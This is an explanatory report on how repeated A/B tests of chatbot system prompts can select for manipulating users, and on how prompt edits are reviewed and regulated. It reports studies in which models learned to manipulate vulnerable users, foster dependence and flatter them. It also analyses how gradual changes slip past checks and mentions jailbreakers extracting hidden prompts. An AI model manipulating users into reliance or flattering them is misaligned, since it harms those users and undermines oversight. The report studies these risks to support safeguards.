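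Ratings of real conversations suggest something similar. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude in conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were still above average when there were signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs that their value judgements or actions had been distorted. Perhaps this is because people can regret an action but don't realise when they have accepted a falsehood. Immediate ratings don't capture regret that comes later, and they may never capture false beliefs.

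An average can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on user feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The users were simulated, and the models were changed through training, which can adjust behaviour in fine detail. But a prompt can also contain conditional instructions, such as one for users who sound lonely, and a test arm's average score would not show which users produced the gain.

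User reactions can favour honesty over agreement. On Ash, the edit named "Honest over agreeable" had one of the clearest gains in next-day return. People may rate a reply highly because it agrees with them, but still return more often to a chatbot whose praise they believe.

### How selection can favour changing users

A selection loop can favour a prompt that changes its users, without planning or predicting the change, if the changed users raise that prompt's later scores. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this mechanism with simple learning programs trained to maximize only their immediate reward.

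In one test, a program repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Whatever the program did in the previous round, defecting now earns half a point more than cooperating, but cooperating now adds a full point to the next round's reward. A program that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −½. Training on immediate reward alone should produce programs that defect, and it almost always did.

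Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The reward stayed the same, but in large populations the learners now often cooperated. The outer loop scored each learner by its reward in the last round of each interval, when a learner that tended to cooperate was probably collecting the bonus from its own previous move. The loop therefore copied such learners, although nobody had trained them to look ahead.

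Cooperation here means giving up reward now to improve one's own later conditions, which the designers did not ask for. A chatbot could do the equivalent by pleasing a user less today in a way that makes her more dependent on it next month.

The effect was stronger with more frequent selection and larger populations. It appeared even when the outer loop stepped in after every round, which left no period longer than one round to optimize over. Krueger and colleagues think correlation is enough to produce the effect in that case. A learner that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating in the previous round, so cooperation and good conditions occur together, and selection favours cooperation as if it had caused those conditions.

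The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. The bonus from a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the one that cooperated gains no advantage over its rivals. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except with small populations and very frequent selection, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

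The remedy did not work well in a more realistic simulation, in which 20 recommenders chose news articles and each choice changed users' interests and which kinds of users kept coming back. The outer loop made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further. Rotating the recommenders among audiences did not prevent this, possibly because they all pushed their audiences in similar ways, so each arrived at an audience that others had already made easier to predict.

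### Rewards that the system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a general form. Most methods of training AI systems assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues let them change, and let the system's actions change them. With $a_t$ for the system's action at step $t$, $m_t$ for the user's state of mind and $H$ for the number of steps that count (in simplified notation), a system that maximizes users' reactions as they occur is maximizing

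$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{m_t}(a_t).$$

The subscript $m_t$ means the user judges each action by whatever preferences she has at the time. A live test that measures return visits is similar, since each visit depends on how the user feels that day.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later exposure at +100. Over $H$ steps the total is $-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$. If doing nothing earns zero, converting Bob gives a higher total from the third step onwards, even though he would not have wanted this before he was converted.

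Carroll and colleagues agree that a short horizon, which counts only users' reactions in the near future, can help limit a system's influence on people. The system has fewer ways to influence them in that time, and slow influence may not produce the favoured reactions before the horizon ends. However, a short horizon also hides later harm. Clickbait gets a click today but erodes the user's trust later, so it looks best when only the next click counts. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

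Changing which of a user's preferences count doesn't solve the problem either. A comparison of eight possible objectives found that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. For example, a therapy chatbot that served only its user's initial preferences would keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts if the user endorsed them at the start. Forbidding all influence would rule out therapy and teaching, whose purpose is to change people.

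### The same prompts under three tests

Neither group studied prompt tests, so applying this theory to them is an inference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 32% of Juno's users visit on any given day if they have variant A, which has no lasting effect. Variant B pleases them less, and only 30% visit at first. But each day a user spends with B raises her daily chance of visiting by one percentage point, starting 14 days after that day, because she gradually stops making decisions without asking Juno. This increase occurs whichever variant she has by then.

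Over 30 days, a user who keeps A makes $30 \times 0.32 = 9.6$ visits on average. A user who keeps B makes

$$30 \times 0.30 + 0.01 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 16) = 10.36.$$

The winner depends on the design of the test. The percentages are the average shares of users who visit per day.

| Test | Variant A | Variant B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 48-hour test | 32.0% | 30.0% | A |
| One 30-day test in which users keep their variant | 32.0% | 34.5% | B |
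| The last of fifteen 48-hour tests, with users reassigned each time | 39.8% | 37.8% | A |

By the fifteenth test, the average user has spent half of her earlier days with B and has become more reliant on Juno. Reassignment spreads these users evenly over both arms. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the immediate appeal of the variants and $\bar{h}$ is the average effect of past exposure, then

$$(a_A + \bar{h}) - (a_B + \bar{h}) = a_A - a_B.$$

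The effects of past tests cancel out, so the comparison leaves out the reliance B created. If users kept the same variant through all fifteen tests, B would win from the ninth onwards, so short tests alone would not cause this omission.

Reassigning users therefore affects a prompt roughly as context swapping affects a learner, because any rewards from the prompt's slow influence on a user go to whichever prompt that user gets next. Ash's operator reshuffles users between 48-hour cycles, which may provide some of this protection. Zhu and colleagues mention the reshuffling only as a reason to treat the cycles as statistically independent, and they note that the same users may appear again in later cycles.

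Other companies may also get the protection by accident. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) describes "user-day" tests, which draw a new set of users every day. Over long periods, these give more precise results than tests of the same size that follow the same people. User-day tests are suitable only if the experimenter doesn't need to detect how users learn from the change.

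Reassignment also makes it hard to trace slow effects to the prompt that caused them. A prompt that teaches people to manage panic attacks might show its value only after a month, too late to be credited for it. Likewise, a prompt that slowly wears people out is not penalised. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, measured such slow effects for ads on Google's search pages. They found that people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, and the results led Google to halve the number of ads in its mobile search.

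### Where the protection fails

A 48-hour test still fully rewards influence that takes effect within that time. If Juno mentions the user's plans for the next day and this brings the user back that day, the test counts the visit. Some reliance may also form quickly. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people's preference for getting advice from friends and family rather than the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker (on a seven-point scale) with the affirming version than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted throughout the study.

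A trait that wins for other reasons can also influence users slowly. If a variant C drew 33% of users on the first day and built the same reliance as B, it would win all three tests in the table. The affirming chatbot seems to be such a case. Users felt better understood by it than by the neutral version from the start, and the gap widened over the three weeks. A loop that selected it for its immediate appeal would also select the slow effect. But the researchers scheduled the conversations, so the study can't show whether people would have come back more often on their own.

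Past exposure cancels out of the comparison only if it affects both arms equally. Reliant users might respond more strongly to the style that made them reliant. If past exposure counted 30% more in B's arm, B would win the fifteenth test by about 40.1% to 39.8% despite the reassignment. A real loop would usually drop B after its first defeat, but it gives every winning prompt to all users, so over time the current prompt can change the people who judge its challengers. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which asking people again about their preferences doesn't help because they have come to want what the system gives them.

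Ash's agents could also mistake correlation for cause when they write new prompts. They search past conversations for behaviours that go with return visits, but nothing in those conversations was randomly assigned. Long-standing users return more often and may also bring out certain behaviours, which the agents could then credit for the returns. A similar correlation caused selection to go wrong in the simple game. The A/B test would still have to confirm the resulting prompt.

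A loop as small and noisy as Ash's might not select for slow influence on users, even if each user stayed with the same variant. Krueger and colleagues saw the strongest effects with large populations and frequent selection, so the worry applies more to a company that tests hundreds of variants on millions of people.

### An experiment that would show it

Internet companies already have a way to measure how past exposure to a product version affects users' behaviour. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) traces it to a design called cookie-cookie-day, named after the browser files that identify users. One group gets the new version every day, while other users get it for the first time on the day of measurement. Both groups see the same product that day, so any difference in behaviour comes from past exposure. The comparison also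 has to count people who have left, because the average over active users can stay stable while the total falls.

A chatbot company could do something similar by keeping users on A or B for 30 days and then giving everyone the same prompt for a week. In the invented example, former B users would be about 17 percentage points more likely to visit on the first day of that week. The company should follow both groups for longer than it expects to need, because, as *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) points out, daily results don't show an effect's long-term size if the effect is still growing or fading when the test ends. More visits wouldn't show whether B had helped people or made them dependent. The company would need another measure for that, such as how well users cope during a week without the chatbot.

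Testing the claim about selection would require running whole loops. In each loop, a company could split users into 20 fixed groups, give each group its own prompt and regularly replace the worst prompts with edited copies of the best. Prompts would stay with their groups in half of the loops and rotate among the groups in the other half. New users would then try the final prompts for a month. If rotation keeps prompts from being credited for slow influence, the prompts from the fixed loops should create more reliance. If both kinds create about the same amount, either the loops were too weak to select for slow influence or most of the reliance came from traits that improve a prompt's results within days. Researchers could start with simulated users, as Williams and Carroll did, but they would have to assume how people become reliant, which nobody has measured.

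## Review and regulation of prompt changes

Developers usually report safety tests for a named model, but an operator can rewrite that model's instructions the day after release. Some companies also test their prompt edits, mostly to protect product quality. Lawmakers have focused on notices to users, procedures for suicidal users and catastrophic harm. A California law enacted in September 2026 comes closest to requiring a check when a chatbot changes, but it's unclear whether a new prompt would trigger that check.

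### What a model's test results cover

Developers publish many of their safety results in a system card, a document released with a new model. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo to agencies that buy AI, describes these cards as covering the training process, known risks, mitigations and benchmark scores.

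A chatbot's result on a safety test depends on both its weights and its system prompt. The developer runs the test with whatever prompt is in place at the time, or with none. After later edits to the prompt, users are talking to a chatbot that might get a different result. Lu and colleagues found with open models that prompts written to defeat safety training can make harmful answers far more common. An ordinary edit to a chatbot's tone will have a far smaller effect, but nobody knows how small until someone repeats the test.

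An operator that ran 48-hour tests like Ash's back to back could revise its prompt about 180 times a year. If its model had about five major updates a year, as GPT-4o did, there would be about 36 versions of the prompt for each version of the model. This is an upper limit, since Slingshot's clinicians need time to review the candidates, and the company has published only eight cycles.

The largest developers also have safety frameworks, which are policies on the tests a model must pass before release. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers significant changes to how the company deploys an existing model, if its earlier findings no longer reasonably apply as a result. A prompt edit could qualify in principle, but the framework deals with severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, and a sentence that makes ChatGPT more flattering would hardly affect those findings.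 After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI separately promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch.

### An instruction that passed weeks of testing

The best-documented failure of prompt testing comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a new model, Opus 4.7, wrote more than its predecessor, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. To shorten its output, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a program) and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the change for several weeks, saw no decline on the evaluations it ran, and released it with the model on 16 April 2026.

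Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. The brevity line lowered performance on one of them by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

Complaints about Claude Code had begun in early March, so this line can't have caused the first of them. Anthropic traced the earlier trouble to two other changes:

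- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users found the tool too slow. It reversed this on 7 April, after users said that they preferred better answers.
- On 26 March, it released a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made the tool forgetful and repetitive. It fixed this on 10 April.

Anthropic found the brevity line while investigating these complaints. Without the other problems, it might not have run the broader tests for some time.

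Complaints also took time to reveal the problems. The three changes affected different users on different dates, so their combined effect looked like a general decline, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Willison (2026) noted that the complaints had been justified but that the models themselves had not caused the problems. The safety and capability results published for those models would not have helped users identify the cause.

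A 3% drop on one evaluation is small, and Anthropic doesn't say how much users' work suffered. For review, it matters more that several weeks of testing missed the drop. More time would not have helped, because the set of tests didn't include the one that could detect the problem. The drop in Claude Code probably occurred because a model works partly from what it has already written, so limiting the text between steps also limits the reasoning available to later steps. Ash's brevity prompt also had an unexpected side effect, sycophancy.

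Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will also keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the model less capable will get a trial period and a gradual release. These commitments concern the quality of one product and don't cover safety testing of Claude's prompts in general.

Testing lines one at a time may also miss problems caused by combinations of lines. Anthropic says that the brevity line did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing each line of a 100-line prompt in turn takes 100 tests, but removing every possible pair takes 4,950. A shorter prompt is easier to test, though shortening one can itself be a very large edit. According to Willison, Claude Code's prompt had recently shrunk by 80% as of July 2026.

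### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the text before release | Unapproved edits and visible mistakes | Effects that the wording doesn't suggest |
| Gates | Faults that the automated checks measure | Faults that nobody thought to measure, and small increases |
| Staged release | Common faults, before most users encounter them | Rare or slow harms |
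| Rollback | Nothing by itself, but it shortens a fault that someone has noticed | Effects that outlast the prompt |
| Holdout | Slow effects, and the sum of many small changes | Which of the changes was responsible |
| Public prompts and change logs | Wording that outsiders object to | Unpublished instructions, and what the wording does in practice |

Review protects a prompt only if the software blocks unapproved edits; at xAI, someone bypassed the review process. Reviewers can also approve harmful changes in good faith. The Claude Code bug got past several human and automated code reviews, even though code bugs are usually easier to reason about than a sentence's effect on a language model.

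A pre-launch review has to be binding on the people who want to launch. Some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed off before its April 2025 update, but OpenAI released the update anyway because their impressions could not block the launch.

Staged release works well against faults that affect many users, but poorly against rare ones. Suppose that a prompt contributes to a mental health crisis in one user out of 10,000. The chance that a first stage of 5,000 users includes even one such person is

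$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{5000} \approx 0.39.$$

Raising this to 95% takes about 30,000 users. Even then, the company would see one or a few crises, and some users would have had one anyway. To recognize the prompt as a cause, the company would need a comparison group and many more users.

Rollback is the easiest safeguard, since restoring an old prompt takes minutes. But the old prompt may not suit a newer model. Anthropic notes that each model behaves slightly differently, and it now advises its staff to restrict model-specific instructions to the model they were written for. An operator that changes models and then restores last year's prompt may therefore be running a combination it has never tested.

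### How small steps add up

A gate that compares each candidate only with the current prompt can let a fault grow without limit. Take a hypothetical chatbot that gives sycophantic replies 2% of the time. Each new prompt improves retention but also raises the sycophancy rate by 0.2 percentage points. After 20 cycles, the rate is

$$2\% + 20 \times 0.2\% = 6\%.$$

At 48 hours per cycle, tripling the rate takes 40 days.

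Suppose that the operator checks $n = 5{,}000$ independent replies in each arm and blocks a candidate if its measured rate is more than two standard errors above the incumbent's. For two arms with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

In the first cycle, this is 0.29 points, larger than the increase the gate is supposed to catch. The next table compares each prompt with the previous one and with the original.

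| Cycle | True rate | Increase over the last prompt | Increase over the first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.7 standard errors | 0.7 standard errors |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 4.0% | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 6.0% | 0.4 | 10.3 |

The gate would block only 6% to 10% of these candidates and delay the climb by a cycle or two. A comparison with the first prompt would very probably reveal the problem by the fifth cycle.

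The operator could try to fix the gate. Blocking every candidate with any measured increase would stop about two-thirds to three-quarters of the bad ones, but also half of those that change nothing. Checking many more replies (about 78,000 per arm, by the rule of thumb used earlier for retention) would usually detect a rise of 0.2 points in a single cycle. The operator would then have to decide whether a rise that small matters, and a product manager with a clear gain in retention might reasonably decide each time that it doesn't. A fixed ceiling, for instance 3%, would avoid both problems, provided that nobody raises it to let a change through.

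Ash's published sycophancy rates show no such climb. But a rise of 0.2 points per cycle would add only 1.6 points over eight cycles, and the company's gates compare each candidate prompt with the latest prompt.

Slingshot could compare its prompts against a fixed baseline without keeping live users on an old prompt, which it objects to on ethical grounds. It could run its first and latest prompts on the same stored conversations and score both sets of replies, much as the New York Times replayed Grok's old prompts. The same version of the automated judge has to score both sets, since a more lenient version would hide an increase in problematic replies. The company also has to rerun the first prompt whenever it changes the model. Measuring how a prompt changes people over several weeks still requires comparing groups of live users.

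### Anthropic's public prompts

Anthropic began publishing the prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024. The first batch covered three models, and Anthropic promised updates (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* quotes Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, as saying that the company would log changes. *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, April 2026) describes how Willison converted the published prompts into a Git repository, so that anyone can see which words changed between two dates.

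If Claude starts ending its replies with questions, anyone can check whether its published prompt now includes an instruction to do so. Outsiders can rarely do this for other chatbots. Secrecy also protects a company less than it may appear to. VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts, winning praise for transparency* describes extracting hidden prompts as a hobby among jailbreakers. The extracted prompts then circulate without dates or any assurance that they are genuine.

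The main argument against relying on publication is that the published text may not be the prompt in use. xAI's repository lacked the lines the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Anthropic's log has a narrower gap. The company's *Release Notes* describe the log as covering the default prompts of the web and mobile apps, so a reader following it would not have seen Claude Code's prompt in April 2026. The public learned the wording of the brevity line from the post-mortem, after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

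A reader would probably have thought that line harmless anyway, as the people who wrote it did. A log would be more useful if each entry also gave the reason for the edit and the new prompt's results on a fixed set of tests. Outsiders could then see a slow climb like the one above, which they couldn't see by comparing the wording of prompts. The company could also publish a prompt's results while keeping part of its text confidential, so it would have less reason to worry about copying.

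### State laws on companion chatbots

*Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), the state's first law on companion chatbots, was enacted in October 2025. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if they might otherwise think it was a person, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know are minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year on crisis referrals. People harmed by a violation can sue. Changing the model or its instructions does not trigger any of these duties.

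An earlier draft of SB 243 would have come closer to regulating the selection loop. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July 2025 text, *SB 243* (2025), lists a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent a companion from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates" and a requirement for regular independent audits. Juno's closing question could have been a problem under the engagement rule if Juno were a companion. The legislature removed both provisions before passing the bill.

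Some of this returned in 2026. On 10 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, which replaces the earlier law's duties towards minors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI publicly supported it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements start on 1 July. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* sets out two duties that depend on changes to the product:

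- Before making a new or "substantially modified" companion available, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them and document how it will reduce those risks.
- An independent auditor must examine the chatbot every two years after a first audit, which is due by January 2029 for existing products, and also before any substantial modification that increases the risk to children.

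The central question is whether a prompt edit counts as a substantial modification. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* reproduces a summary, written before the governor signed the bill, in which the risk assessment covers the chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation". A system prompt would naturally count as part of the configuration, but changing a single sentence of it may not be a substantial modification. The operator's own risk assessment determines whether a modification increases the risk enough to require an audit.

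An operator that compares each edit only with the previous prompt can honestly conclude 20 times that the change is insubstantial, even if the 20 edits together triple the rate of flattery. If regular audits are two years apart, an operator that revises its prompt every 48 hours can make about 365 changes between them. Regulators could prevent such changes from accumulating unnoticed by requiring operators to compare each new version with the last one assessed.

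The law also regulates behaviour directly. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from doing the following with children, among other things:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praising or flattering the child out of proportion to the context.

A search for higher retention might produce these habits, and the operator is responsible for them whether they come from training, a prompt or a character's description. By default, children are also limited to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, which limits what an operator can gain from holding their attention. Adults get none of these protections unless the operator applies the children's rules to everyone instead of checking ages. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent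 violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Until 2032, operators with annual revenue under $500 million, probably including most companion start-ups, are exempt from at least the duty to report their audits.

New York's companion law has been in force since 5 November 2025. Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* describes the two main duties as disclosing that the companion is an AI and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* adds that operators must give users the disclosure at the start and at least every three hours. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An operator could meet these duties and still select its persona every other day based on how well it retains users.

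### Laws on powerful models

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is instead aimed at "critical harm", which it defines as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A prompt that makes a chatbot clingy is unlikely to cause harm on that scale. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general announced a unit in November 2026 to lead enforcement of this and other AI safety laws.

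The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require providers to have high-risk systems reassessed after a "substantial modification" once the relevant provisions apply. This means an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A prompt edit could qualify, because the definition depends on the effect of a change rather than the technique. However, the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit, and most companion and general-purpose chatbots fall outside it.

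Separate duties under the Act apply to companies that develop general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Editing a prompt involves no training, so it generally would not make the firm a provider. Under a voluntary code of practice for the most capable models, companies should assess risks that include harmful manipulation, and update their risk report if something materially undermines its conclusions. A new persona could conceivably do so, but the company would have to notice the effect before it could update the report.

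The Act also bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. This ban applies to any kind of chatbot. But if a company kept whichever prompts brought users back, and one worked by making lonely people feel guilty, it might be hard to show that anyone used the technique purposefully.

### Inquiries and government purchasing

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the operator of Character.AI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The answers should help show whether a company selects personas based on user reactions. This type of order requires companies to provide information, but doesn't by itself require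 them to change anything.

The federal government can also demand information as a customer. Vought's memo implements a presidential order against ideological bias in AI that agencies buy. For every language model, agencies must ask for the acceptable use policy, the system or model card, user guides and a way to report biased answers. System prompts, which can change from one day to the next, appear only on a second list of items that an agency may request if it needs more assurance. That list also includes prompts added by a vendor that resells another company's model.

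A footnote in the memo advises agencies to consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds features or components. It does not mention edits to a prompt already in use. Agencies had until March 2026 to put the memo into their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) did so in a May 2026 letter. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, went further. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, would have required contractors to report any change to the service that materially increases bias or weakens safety guardrails. The report would have been due within seven days of identifying the change and would have had to explain how the contractor had evaluated it. The government could also have run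 its own tests at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Such tests cover the weights, the prompt and everything else together, so they apply whichever part changed. The duty to report is weaker, because the seven days begin only when the contractor identifies a harmful change, and a contractor that doesn't test its prompt edits may never do so.

In June 2026, the agency replaced this draft after objections from industry. The new version counts a company that adapts a model through system prompts as an "integrator" with its own obligations, which implies that a prompt can determine how a system behaves. But contractors would not have to disclose trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring, and some will presumably claim that their prompts qualify. The General Services Administration's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information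 and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until 3 August 2026, so this was still a proposal that summer. If adopted, the clause would cover only systems that process government data.

### The case for and against approval in advance

A rule could require someone outside the product team to approve each prompt before release. An approver who doesn't gain from higher retention is more likely to ask about the new prompt's effects other than retention, and could insist on comparing it with a fixed baseline. Outside approval would matter most for mental-health chatbots and products that children use.

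Requiring approval for prompt changes would also delay repairs. A 30-day approval period would have held back OpenAI's same-day prompt fix for ChatGPT's sycophancy for a month. It would also limit an operator that builds each edit on the last to about 12 revisions a year instead of 180. That would slow harmful drift, but it would slow the removal of annoying or dangerous habits just as much. Ash's loop seems to have removed several such habits.

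Operators could be allowed to restore a version that has already passed its tests without retesting it. Anthropic could then still have withdrawn the brevity line at once. But OpenAI's instruction against flattery and xAI's instruction not to rely on Musk's views were new text, which can have side effects even when it is meant to fix a problem. An emergency edit could go live immediately and expire after a week unless it passes the full set of tests by then. A company could abuse this by calling every edit an emergency, but a dated public log would make that easy to spot.
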